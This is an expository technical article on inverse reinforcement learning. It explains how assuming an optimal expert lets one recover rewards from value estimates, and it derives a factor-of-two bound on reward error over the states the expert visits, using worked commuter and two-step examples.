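# The assumption that the expert acts optimally in inverse reinforcement learning, and how it bounds the reward error where the expert goes

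## Inverse reinforcement learning and what it assumes about the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the algorithm receives a record of behaviour and has to find a reward function that accounts for it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), he already had models of human and animal behaviour in mind, because such models are hard to specify directly.

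Economists have worked on much the same problem under another name. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, describes a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants the utility function behind their choices, and an engineer who watches expert pilots fly a helicopter and wants a reward that reproduces their flying. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward can be useful for imitation even if it has little to do with the demonstrator's real intentions. Such a reward would not help the economist, who wants to know what the workers prefer.

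Either way, the method needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. The simplest is that the demonstrator, usually called the expert, acts optimally. This is often wrong for people, who make mistakes and have limited information. Much of the theory still relies on it, because it lets a theorist replace a maximum over all actions with the value of the observed action.

### States, actions and values

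The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Take a commuter leaving the office. Her options, with rewards that stand for how tiresome she finds each leg, are these:

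| Where she is | What she does | Reward | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | walks to the station | −10 | Station |
| Office | walks to the bus stop | −5 | Bus stop |
| Station | takes the train | −20 | Home |
| Station | takes a taxi | −30 | Home |
| Bus stop | waits for the bus | −40 | Home |
| Bus stop | walks all the way | −60 | Home |
| Home | stays | 0 | Home |

Each action here has only one possible outcome. If the train sometimes failed to run and left her on the platform, we would need the transition probabilities, but nothing that follows would change.

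A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a cost of 20 one step from now weighs 18 today. Two functions keep track of expected return. $V^\pi(s)$ is what an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For a fixed policy they satisfy the Bellman equation

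$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)).$$

The best achievable values, $Q^*$ and $V^*$, satisfy a different one:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Each equation has exactly one solution, and only the second contains a maximum over actions.

That maximum causes problems for an observer who has only a record of behaviour. Going to the station and taking the train is worth $-10 + 0.9 \times (-20) = -28$. If the commuter's policy were to walk home from the bus stop, the first equation would value going there at $-5 + 0.9 \times (-60) = -59$. The second equation uses the better of the two options at the bus stop, which is the bus, and gives $-41$. To compute this, an observer has to compare two actions in a place where the commuter never goes.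 The maximum also complicates the algebra. For a fixed policy, the value of the sum of two rewards is the sum of their values, but this generally fails for optimal values because the two rewards may favour different actions.

### Filling in the reward column

In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown and the observer must infer it from the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They considered the case where the observer knows the whole policy and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

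Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a finite problem with rewards that depend on the state alone. Write $R$ for the vector of state rewards, $P_E$ for the transition matrix under the expert's policy, and $P_a$ for the transition matrix under some other action $a$. The fixed-policy Bellman equation then has the solution $V^{\pi_E} = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1}R$, and the expert's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal exactly when

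$$\big(P_E(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

for every state $i$ and every alternative action $a$. In words, the expert's action must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as the next states after $a$. All the values in the condition belong to the expert's own fixed policy, so it is linear in $R$, and a linear programme can search the solutions.

Too many rewards satisfy the condition. $R = 0$ always does, and so does any constant, because if every state, including being home, gives the same reward forever, every policy earns the same return and is therefore optimal. When rewards may depend on the action, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) mention another example in a footnote to *Offline Inverse RL*, a reward that gives 0 to whatever the expert does and −1 to everything else. This reward fits any deterministic expert but doesn't explain why the expert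 acts that way.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and used heuristics to address it. Their linear programme maximises the gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best one, summed over states, with a penalty on large rewards and a cap on their size. This gives a single answer, but the preference for large gaps is Ng and Russell's choice and isn't derived from the expert's behaviour.

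A less obvious ambiguity survives even if one throws out silly rewards. Pick any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\Phi(s')\big].$$

This is potential shaping. Some authors reverse the signs, which makes no difference because $\Phi$ is arbitrary. Along any trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the first, $\Phi(s_0)$. So every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same amount, $Q^*(s,a)$ becomes $Q^*(s,a) + \Phi(s)$, and the ranking of actions within each state does not change.

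If $\Phi$ is 100 at the station and 0 elsewhere, the reward for walking to the station becomes $-10 - 90 = -100$, the reward for the train becomes $-20 + 100 = 80$, and the reward for the taxi becomes 70. These rewards would imply that the commuter strongly dislikes walking to the station and strongly likes trains. But she still goes to the station and takes the train, and the total from the office is still $-100 + 0.9 \times 80 = -28$.

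Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping and multiplication by a positive constant always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change to the reward may alter it unless one assumes more about the environment. In a single, fixed environment, other changes can also preserve the optimal policy, so scale and shaping don't account for all the ambiguity, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, the commuter would behave exactly the same if her taxi cost 300 instead of 30, but no choice of $\Phi$ or scale turns one table into the other.

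The exact answer is in Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For rewards on states and actions it comes to this: a second reward $r_2$ has the same optimal actions as the first if and only if some function $\Psi$ satisfies

$$r_2(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

in every state, with equality for precisely the actions that were optimal to begin with. $\Psi$ plays the part of a new value function. The equalities leave the freedom of shaping, and the inequalities add a second freedom, which is to make inferior actions as bad as one likes. An expert who chooses with softmax noise, taking better actions more often but every action sometimes, gives away more, and Kang shows that in that model shaping is all that remains.

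### What counts as an error in the reward

Suppose an algorithm returns the shaped reward, with 80 for the train. That reward is off by 100 compared with the table, but it is consistent with everything the commuter does.

Two rewards can also be close together and still recommend opposite choices. Multiplying the whole table by 0.001 gives one reward, and flipping all its signs gives another. The two differ by at most 0.12 in any entry, but they recommend opposite choices everywhere except at home. Skalse and Abate criticise earlier work on these grounds for measuring the error by the Euclidean distance between reward functions. They replace it with a family of distances that give upper and lower bounds on the return an agent could lose by optimising one reward when the other is the true one.

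We therefore have to specify what "the reward error" is measured against before we can bound it. One option is to normalise the reward, as econometricians do, by treating the reward of one action per state as known in advance, often as zero. In the classic study of bus-engine maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost the modeller takes as given. Kang proves that this normalisation determines the rest of the reward for a softmax expert, provided the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's choice probabilities. It determines less for an expert who always takes the best action. Fixing the train's reward at −20, along with the reward of one action in each other state, rules out shaping, but the taxi's reward can still be any value at or below −20. Choosing a single reward to measure against then requires a further rule.

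The other option is to estimate all the rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour instead of choosing one. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) studies this whole class, now usually called the feasible reward set. In that line of work, an error is a distance between the true set and the estimated one. This seems a more suitable target for a deterministic expert, since it requires no information that the demonstrations cannot supply. However, anyone who wants to train an agent still has to pick one reward from the set.

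### Where the expert goes

Demonstrations carry information about some states and none about others, so the theory needs a measure of where the expert spends its time. The occupancy of the expert's policy is

$$d_E(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s),$$

with the probability taken over the expert's own trajectories from the starting distribution. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to one. The commuter is at the office at step 0, at the station at step 1 and at home from then on, which gives occupancies of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81. The bus stop has occupancy 0.

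Occupancy turns expected return into a weighted average of rewards. If $J(\pi)$ denotes the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the start, then

$$J(\pi_E) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\big[r(s,\pi_E(s))\big],$$

and for the commuter this is $(0.1 \times (-10) + 0.09 \times (-20))/0.1 = -28$, as before. It also shows what a bound on the *average* error under $d_E$ is worth. Four fifths of the weight falls on sitting at home. A large mistake about the train, with a weight of 0.09, barely moves the average, and a mistake about the bus stop does not move it at all.

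The expert's support is the set of states the expert reaches with positive probability, together with the actions it takes there. The commuter's support includes the office, the station and her home. An observer will see only states and actions in this set, no matter how many evenings they follow her.

### Three readings of "the expert is optimal"

Papers use the phrase for conditions that are not quite the same:

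- The expert takes a best action in every state: $V^*(s) = Q^*(s,\pi_E(s))$ for all $s$.
- The expert takes a best action in every state it visits: the same equation, but only for states on its support.
- The expert earns the highest possible expected return from the start: $J(\pi_E) = \max_\pi J(\pi)$.

Ng and Russell's linear condition requires the expert to act optimally in every state, and so does the feasible set as Metelli and colleagues first defined it. Lazzati and colleagues instead use the condition on expected return. They argue that optimality in states the expert never reaches is unnecessary for training a policy with maximal return, and impossible to enforce when the learner has only a fixed dataset that omits those states.

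Suppose the commuter goes to the station and takes the train, but would walk out of impatience if she ever found herself at the bus stop. The bus would be better (−40 against −60), so she does not act optimally in every state, but the return she gets starting from the office is still the best available. A method that assumes she acts optimally in every state would have to reject the table that describes her preferences if its data somehow included her habit at the bus stop.

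By contrast, optimality on the support is equivalent to maximal expected return. Lazzati and colleagues prove a version of this for problems with a fixed number of steps, and it also holds in the discounted setting. The condition on visited states is more convenient for deriving bounds because it applies to each state separately. We call this condition expert-action optimality: $V^*(s) = Q^*(s,\pi_E(s))$ for every state $s$ on the expert's support.

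The equivalence requires the condition to use the optimal values, $Q^*$, rather than the values $Q^{\pi_E}$ of the expert's own policy. If the reward for taking the bus in the table were raised to −15, the bus stop would be the better choice from the office, at $-5 + 0.9 \times (-15) = -18.5$ against −28 for the station, and a commuter who walks to the station would be making a mistake. But if the bus stop is evaluated assuming that she would walk home from it, its value is −59 and the station appears better. Using $Q^{\pi_E}$ therefore hides her mistake at the office, because her policy also chooses badly at the bus stop, which she never visits. Lazzati and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the expert's actions to be best under every policy that agrees with the expert's on its support, whatever that policy does elsewhere.

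Rewards off the support are therefore not completely unconstrained. Waiting for the bus could have a reward of +1000, as long as the reward for walking to the bus stop is negative enough to offset it. A reward of −1000 is enough, since the detour is then worth $-1000 + 900 = -100$. More generally, Skalse and colleagues say that the reward is effectively unconstrained outside the visited states, except that the rewards for transitions leaving the visited states may have to compensate for the rewards beyond them.

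### What the assumption leaves open

The assumption that the expert acts optimally gives an equation for one action per state, the one the expert takes. For every other action in a visited state, it gives only the inequality $Q^*(s,a) \le Q^*(s,\pi_E(s))$, and the gap between the two sides can be zero or large.

Equality means that the two actions are tied. If the taxi cost 20 as well, a commuter who always took the train would still be optimal, and an observer who concluded that she dislikes taxis would be wrong. When an expert is deterministic, an observer can't tell whether an action it never takes is worse than the one it chose or equally good. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by studying experts that take every optimal action with positive probability, which they call maximally supportive. With enough data from such an expert, an action that never appears in a visited state must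 be strictly worse. This assumes more than optimality, and it is a strong assumption for human demonstrators, who tend to repeat the same choice out of habit.

Sometimes the expert's behavior can be optimal only if another action is just as good. For example, someone with two chairs might always stay in whichever one she is sitting in. If the reward depends only on the chair, staying in the first is optimal only if its reward is at least as high as the second's, and staying in the second is optimal only if the reverse is true. The two rewards must therefore be equal, so moving would have been just as good. Komanduru and Honorio single out problems of this kind, in which a non-zero reward makes the expert's policy optimal but no reward makes it strictly optimal.

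Ties also affect how much data a learner needs. Komanduru and Honorio's learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples, and a small error there can turn a tie into a preference for the wrong action. They therefore assume that some reward whose entries have absolute values summing to 1 satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities by a margin of at least $\beta > 0$, in every state and for every alternative action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, their method then needs on the order of $(n^2/\beta^2)\log(nk)$ samples to find, with high probability, a reward that makes the expert optimal under the true transition probabilities. Halving $\beta$ quadruples this number, which grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. Assuming that the expert acts optimally does not by itself guarantee any positive lower bound on $\beta$.

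## A small worked example: how the assumption removes the maximum over actions

The Bellman equation for optimal values starts from a reward and defines $Q^*$. If we move the reward to the other side, we get a formula that runs in the opposite direction:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

*Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* calls an expression of this kind a "reversed Bellman equation". The reward for an action is the action's value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An observer who knew $Q^*$ and the transition probabilities could compute the entire reward function by subtraction.

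What an observer has in practice is an estimate, $\hat Q$. Putting it through the same formula gives an estimated reward,

$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\Big],$$

and we want to know how far $\hat r$ is from $r$ at the actions the expert takes. Here $r$ is one fixed target reward and $Q^*$ is the optimal value function that goes with it. The observer knows the transition probabilities. (Estimating them adds an error of its own, which Metelli and colleagues bound.)

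### Two steps and two actions

This example uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and an episode of two steps. The agent starts in $s_0$, where action $a$ leads to $s_1$ and action $b$ leads to $s_2$, both with zero reward. In $s_1$, action $a$ gives a reward of 10 and action $b$ gives 4. In $s_2$, every action gives 2. The episode ends after the second step, and all later rewards and values are zero.

| State | Action | True reward | $Q^*$ | $\hat Q$ |
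|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $a$ | 0 | 9 | 9.2 |
| $s_0$ | $b$ | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| $s_1$ | $a$ | 10 | 10 | 10.5 |
| $s_1$ | $b$ | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| $s_2$ | any | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The expert plays $a$ in both $s_0$ and $s_1$, which is optimal. The estimate is good for both, with errors of 0.2 and 0.5, but it is off by 11 for $b$ in $s_1$. No demonstration contains that state-action pair, so a function approximator could output almost anything there.

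Now compute the reward for playing $a$ in $s_0$. The formula with the full maximum picks out the 15 and gives

$$\hat r(s_0,a) = 9.2 - 0.9 \times 15 = -4.3.$$

If we use the estimated value of the expert's action in $s_1$ instead of the maximum, we get

$$\hat r(s_0,a) = 9.2 - 0.9 \times 10.5 = -0.25.$$

The true reward is 0. This replacement would change nothing if we used the true values, because the expert's action in $s_1$ is optimal and so $\max_{a'} Q^*(s_1,a') = Q^*(s_1,a) = 10$. The assumption only lets the observer replace the maximum with the value of an action they have seen, and so ignore $\hat Q$'s estimates for the other actions.

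### The error, term by term

Write $\delta(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)$ for the error of the estimate. Two more quantities measure how far the expert's action falls short of the best one. The expert gap uses the true values and the learner gap uses the estimated ones:

$$G_E(s) = \max_{a} Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi_E(s)), \qquad G_L(s) = \max_{a} \hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,\pi_E(s)).$$

Neither can be negative. Each maximum is therefore the value of the expert's action plus a gap. Substitute this into the formulas for $r$ and $\hat r$ and subtract one from the other. At the expert's action in any state $s$,

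$$\hat r - r = \delta(s,\pi_E(s)) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\delta(s',\pi_E(s'))\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[G_L(s')\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[G_E(s')\big].$$

This is an identity, so it holds for every $\hat Q$ and every expert, good or bad. In the example, the learner gap in $s_1$ is $15 - 10.5 = 4.5$ and the expert gap is zero, so the error is $0.2 - 0.45 - 4.05 + 0 = -4.3$. Nearly all of it comes from the learner gap. A learner gap makes the reward too low, and an expert gap makes it too high.

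What could an observer say without assuming anything about the expert? The standard tool is an inequality that Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove on the way to showing that value iteration converges: the maxima of two functions differ by at most the largest difference between the functions. The proof takes one line. If $\hat Q$ has the larger maximum, look at the action where it attains it. There $Q^*$ is no larger than its own maximum, so the difference between the maxima is at most the difference at that action. The other case is symmetric. Applied to the reward formula, this gives

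$$|\hat r - r| \le |\delta(s,\pi_E(s))| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} |\delta(s',a')|\Big].$$

The bound now contains the error at every action in the next state, including actions that no one has seen the expert take. For $s_0$ it is $0.2 + 0.9 \times 11 = 10.1$. More demonstrations would not reduce it, since this expert will never play $b$ in $s_1$. When both gaps are zero, the identity gives $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.65$, and further demonstrations show the actions whose errors appear in it.

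### Why both gaps have to vanish

The expert's action has to be greedy (that is, have the highest value) for both $Q^*$ and $\hat Q$. An optimal expert alone is not enough, since the expert in the example is optimal and the full formula still returned −4.3.

The gaps also cancel if $\hat Q$ equals $Q^*$ at every action. Then $G_L = G_E$ everywhere, and $\hat r$ is exact no matter how badly the expert behaves. But to rely on this, the observer would have to know that $\hat Q$ is right about the unseen actions, and the optimality assumption is meant to avoid that requirement.

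$G_L$ depends only on the estimate and the expert's observed action, so the learner can compute it and reduce it by changing $\hat Q$. But $G_E$ depends on the true values of actions that nobody tried. The learner can't compute it from demonstrations, so we have to assume that $G_E = 0$.

When $\hat r$ comes from the formula with the full maximum, $\hat Q$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for $\hat r$. That equation has only one solution, so $\hat Q$ is the optimal value function of the learned reward, and $G_L$ is what the expert would lose by its choice if the learned reward were the true one. Requiring $G_L = 0$ therefore means requiring the learned reward to explain the behaviour it was learned from. One way to get $G_L$ close to zero is to fit $\hat Q$ as the score function of a classifier that predicts the expert's actions, since a classifier picks the action with the highest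 score.

Papers do not always distinguish the two conditions. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which fits a reward by maximum likelihood, has a lemma that the expert's action maximises $Q^*(s,\cdot)$ at each visited state, and concludes that the expert earns the highest possible return. The lemma concerns $G_L$, because $Q^*$ is defined by the learned reward, although it reads like expert-action optimality. An expert whose action is suboptimal under its true reward could still satisfy the lemma, because another reward can make that action optimal.

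A learner can also remove the $G_L$ term more simply, by leaving $\hat Q$ alone and replacing the maximum in the formula with the expert's action, which is how we got the figure of −0.25. The identity then loses its third term, whatever $\hat Q$ contains. But $\hat Q$ still contains the 15, and the learned reward for $b$ in $s_1$ is also 15, because the episode ends afterwards and there is nothing to subtract. An agent trained on this reward goes to $s_1$ and plays $b$. By the true reward it collects $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, while the expert collects 9.

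The learned reward was off by only 0.25 and 0.5 at the expert's two actions, yet an agent that optimised it lost more than half of the return. A lemma of Metelli and colleagues shows that controlling the error in the optimal values requires an accurate reward both where the truly optimal policy goes and where the policy trained on the learned reward goes. The error identity covers the reward only at the expert's actions, and the trained agent takes a different action in $s_1$. If $\hat Q(s_1,b)$ had been 10.4, just under the value for $a$, the reward for $b$ would still have been wrong by 6.4, but the trained agent would have copied the expert.

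### Averaging over the states the expert visits

Now suppose that both gaps are zero on the expert's support. The error at one state depends on $\delta$ in that state and in the states that follow it. To make this a statement about averages, we need to compare how often the expert arrives in each state with how often it is there.

The occupancy $d_E$ answers this through a bookkeeping equation, which Agarwal and colleagues state for any policy. With $\mu$ for the starting distribution,

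$$d_E(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s} d_E(s)\,P(s' \mid s,\pi_E(s)).$$

Whenever the expert is in a state, it either started there or came from somewhere. Dropping the starting term leaves an inequality: $\gamma$ times the distribution of next states is at most $d_E$ itself, in every state. Take absolute values in the error identity, average over $d_E$, and apply this to the second term:

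$$\mathbb{E}_{d_E}|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{d_E}|\delta(s,\pi_E(s))| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\mathbb{E}_{s'}|\delta(s',\pi_E(s'))| \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}|\delta(s,\pi_E(s))|.$$

The mean reward error where the expert goes is at most twice the mean value error where the expert goes.

In the example, $s_0$ has occupancy 0.1, $s_1$ has 0.09, and the remaining occupancy is at the end of the episode, where there is no error. The mean of $|\delta|$ is $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.09 \times 0.5 = 0.065$, so the bound is twice that, 0.13. If the formula uses the expert's action, the mean reward error is $0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.09 \times 0.5 = 0.07$, which is within the bound. If it uses the full maximum, with a learner gap of 4.5, the mean error is 0.475, well over the bound.

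The factor of two arises because an error in $\hat Q$ at one state can affect the reward at two steps. Suppose $\hat Q$ is exact in $s_0$ but 0.5 too high at the expert's action in $s_1$. The reward in $s_1$ is then too high by 0.5, and the reward for the step into $s_1$ is too low by 0.45. Weighted by their occupancies of 0.09 and 0.1, these errors contribute 0.045 each. The total of 0.09 is exactly twice the mean of $|\delta|$, so no smaller constant would work in general.

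This bound lacks two things that bounds of this sort usually have. One is the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which represents the effective length of the task. Agarwal and colleagues show that an agent acting greedily on $\hat Q$ can lose up to $2\max|\delta|/(1-\gamma)$ in value, because it may make a small mistake at every step and the mistakes add up. Computing rewards from values takes only one subtraction, so errors don't accumulate.

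The other is a coverage factor, which appears when the data come from one distribution and the guarantee is about another. Kakade and Langford's main result (2002, *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*) includes one. Their algorithm stops when its policy has little left to gain, on average, in the states it visits from its training starts. The optimal policy may spend its time in other states, so their bound on the remaining loss includes the largest ratio between the two policies' state occupancies, which can be enormous.

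In the reward bound, both averages are over $d_E$, so the ratio is 1. If the learner had fitted $\hat Q$ on data in which $s_1$ was ten times rarer than in the expert's trajectories, an error in $s_1$ would count ten times as much in the bound as in the fit. If we keep the maximum over actions, the ratio for $b$ in $s_1$ has a zero in the denominator.

### Where a small $\delta$ would come from

The bound guarantees that the reward is close if $\hat Q$ is close to $Q^*$ at the expert's actions. Demonstrations do not establish this condition, because they only show which action has the highest value in a state, while a small $\delta$ requires the numerical values to be close.

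If $\hat Q = 0$ everywhere, the expert's action ties for best in every state, so $G_L = 0$ and the expert's behaviour doesn't contradict the estimate. The learned reward is also zero, which is the degenerate solution from Ng and Russell's analysis. At the expert's two actions, $\delta$ is −9 and −10, with a mean absolute value of 1.8, so the bound allows a mean reward error of up to 3.6. The actual error is 0.9, so the bound holds, but it is of no use to the observer.

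More plausible estimates have the same problem. Potential shaping adds $\Phi(s)$ to $Q^*$, so $\delta$ becomes $\Phi$. This error can't be detected from the expert's behaviour, and neither can the error from doubling $Q^*$.

If the target is the whole feasible reward set, the factor-of-two bound is uninformative. Any $\hat Q$ with $G_L = 0$ on the expert's support gives, when $\hat r$ is computed with the full maximum, a reward under which the expert is optimal from the starting states. This $\hat r$ belongs to the set, so its distance from the set is zero however large $\delta$ is. The bound is informative only when a particular target is fixed and additional information ties $\hat Q$ to it, such as observed returns, known rewards for some of the actions, or a model of the expert's noise.

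### When the expert makes a mistake

If the expert still goes to $s_1$ but plays $b$ there, it gets 4 when it could have had 10, so the expert gap in $s_1$ becomes 6.

Suppose the observer has the correct optimal value for the first step, $Q^*(s_0,a) = 9$, perhaps from a better demonstrator, and assumes that the present expert's choice of $b$ is optimal. The best one can get from $s_1$ then appears to be 4, and

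$$\hat r(s_0,a) = 9 - 0.9 \times 4 = 5.4.$$

The true reward is still 0. This calculation has no estimation error, so by the identity the whole 5.4 comes from $\gamma G_E(s_1) = 0.9 \times 6$. The observer sees a step worth 9 that leads to a state apparently worth 4, and must infer that the step itself has a reward of $9 - 0.9 \times 4 = 5.4$. The expert's mistake is in $s_1$, but the error in the reward appears one step earlier.

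The same error would arise if the commuter from the first section took the taxi from the station out of absent-mindedness. An observer who knew that going to the station is worth −28 would infer a reward of $-28 - 0.9 \times (-30) = -1$ for the walk there, but its true reward is −10.

Now let the observer use the expert's own value for the first step. This expert gets $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ after playing $a$ in $s_0$, so $Q^{\pi_E}(s_0,a) = 3.6$ and

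$$\hat r(s_0,a) = 3.6 - 0.9 \times 4 = 0,$$

which is correct. The expert is as bad as before. The calculation works because the fixed-policy Bellman equation holds for any policy at all, and rearranging it gives $r(s,a) = Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q^{\pi_E}(s',\pi_E(s'))]$ with no maximum to worry about. If $\hat Q$ is an estimate of $Q^{\pi_E}$ and $\delta$ is its error against $Q^{\pi_E}$, the factor-of-two bound goes through word for word for a suboptimal expert.

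So evaluating the expert is different from assuming that it is optimal. The figure of 5.4 came from mixing the two, by using an optimal value on one side of the subtraction and the expert's own value on the other. When the expert is optimal on its support, $Q^{\pi_E}$ and $Q^*$ agree at the expert's actions, so mixing them does no harm. This is probably why people easily lose track of which one an argument depends on.

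The inference about the actions the expert did not take fails when the expert is suboptimal. After seeing $b$ in $s_1$, an observer who assumes optimality concludes that $a$ is worth at most 4 there, when it is actually worth 10. Knowing $Q^{\pi_E}$ at the expert's actions cannot correct this error, because those values contain no information about $a$. Training an agent on a reward that keeps the value of $a$ at or below 4 gives it no incentive to do better than the expert's 3.6, although 9 was available.

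That may be acceptable for pure imitation. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* by Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), the learner aims to match the expert's return, and the algorithm mainly requires that the learner's function class can represent $Q^{\pi_E}$. The expert does not have to be optimal, because the goal does not depend on the best possible return.

### What the mistakes cost in return

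The expert gap is a quantity for each state, and it would be more convenient to know how it relates to the return the expert loses overall. The link is the performance difference lemma. Agarwal and colleagues credit it to Kakade and Langford, noting that earlier analyses contained it implicitly, and Viano and colleagues also cite work by Howard from 1960. In the form needed here it is

$$J^* - J_E = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\big[G_E(s)\big],$$

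where $J^*$ is the best achievable return from the start and $J_E$ is the expert's.

The proof is a cancellation. By the definition of $Q^*$, the expert gap at step $t$ of the expert's own trajectory is

$$G_E(s_t) = V^*(s_t) - r(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t\big].$$

Multiply by $\gamma^t$, sum over all steps and take the expectation. Each $V^*(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a minus sign and then again, at the next step, with a plus sign. What survives is the expected $V^*(s_0)$, which is $J^*$, minus the discounted sum of the rewards, which is $J_E$. The left side is the discounted sum of the gaps, and by the definition of occupancy this equals their mean under $d_E$ divided by $1-\gamma$. For the expert who plays $b$ in $s_1$, the gaps are 0 and 6, the discounted sum is $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, and indeed $9 - 3.6 = 5.4$. (A course note, *Performance Difference Lemma*,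 reaches the general result by recursion and sets the version for a fixed number of undiscounted steps as an exercise. In that version the loss here would be 6.)

The equivalence claimed in the first section now follows. The gaps are never negative, so their mean under $d_E$ is zero exactly when the gap is zero in every state the expert visits (those with positive occupancy). Hence $J_E = J^*$ if and only if $V^*(s) = Q^*(s,\pi_E(s))$ in all of those states. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for a fixed number of steps, and the lemma gives the discounted case.

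It matters that the gaps come from $Q^*$ and that the average is over the expert's states. The lemma holds for any pair of policies, so one can also swap their roles, taking the values from $Q^{\pi_E}$ and averaging over the states that an optimal policy visits. The commuter who passes up a bus ride costing only 15, and who would walk home from the bus stop, loses 9.5. The swapped version computes this loss as $-31 + 0.9 \times 45$. Under her own values, the optimal first step loses 31, and the second step, at a bus stop she never visits, gains 45 before discounting. Because the terms have different signs, a total of zero would not imply that each term is zero, and the second term depends on a state for which there is no data.

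Viano and colleagues also run into the data problem, because they compare the expert with a learner by averaging the expert's values over the *learner's* states. Their algorithm therefore asks the expert what it would do in the states the learner reaches. They prove that, if the only assumption is that the learner can represent $Q^{\pi_E}$, any method working from fixed demonstrations needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the class of expert policies.

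The lemma also limits the damage a suboptimal expert does to the reward. Keep $G_L$ out of the way, either by making it zero or by writing the expert's action into the formula. The remaining bias at each of the expert's actions is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[G_E(s')]$. Averaging over $d_E$ and using the inequality for next states once more,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\big[\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[G_E(s')]\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{d_E}[G_E] \;=\; (1-\gamma)(J^* - J_E).$$

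Together with the earlier bound,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_E}|\hat r - r| \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}|\delta(s,\pi_E(s))| + (1-\gamma)(J^* - J_E).$$

In the example, the bias is 5.4 in $s_0$, which has occupancy 0.1, so the mean bias is 0.54. This equals $(1-\gamma)(J^*-J_E) = 0.1 \times 5.4$. The factor $1-\gamma$ appears only because $d_E$ is normalised. Summed over an episode with discounting, the spurious reward is at most the return the expert lost by acting suboptimally. An expert whose total return is nearly optimal therefore causes little reward error on average, even if it chooses badly in a few rare states.

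The inequality is strict when the expert errs at the first step, because there is no earlier step whose inferred reward the mistake could distort. If the expert plays $b$ in $s_0$ and ends up in $s_2$, it loses $9 - 1.8 = 7.2$, but the reward inferred for that step, $1.8 - 0.9 \times 2 = 0$, is correct. The only false conclusion is that $a$ in $s_0$ is worth at most 1.8.

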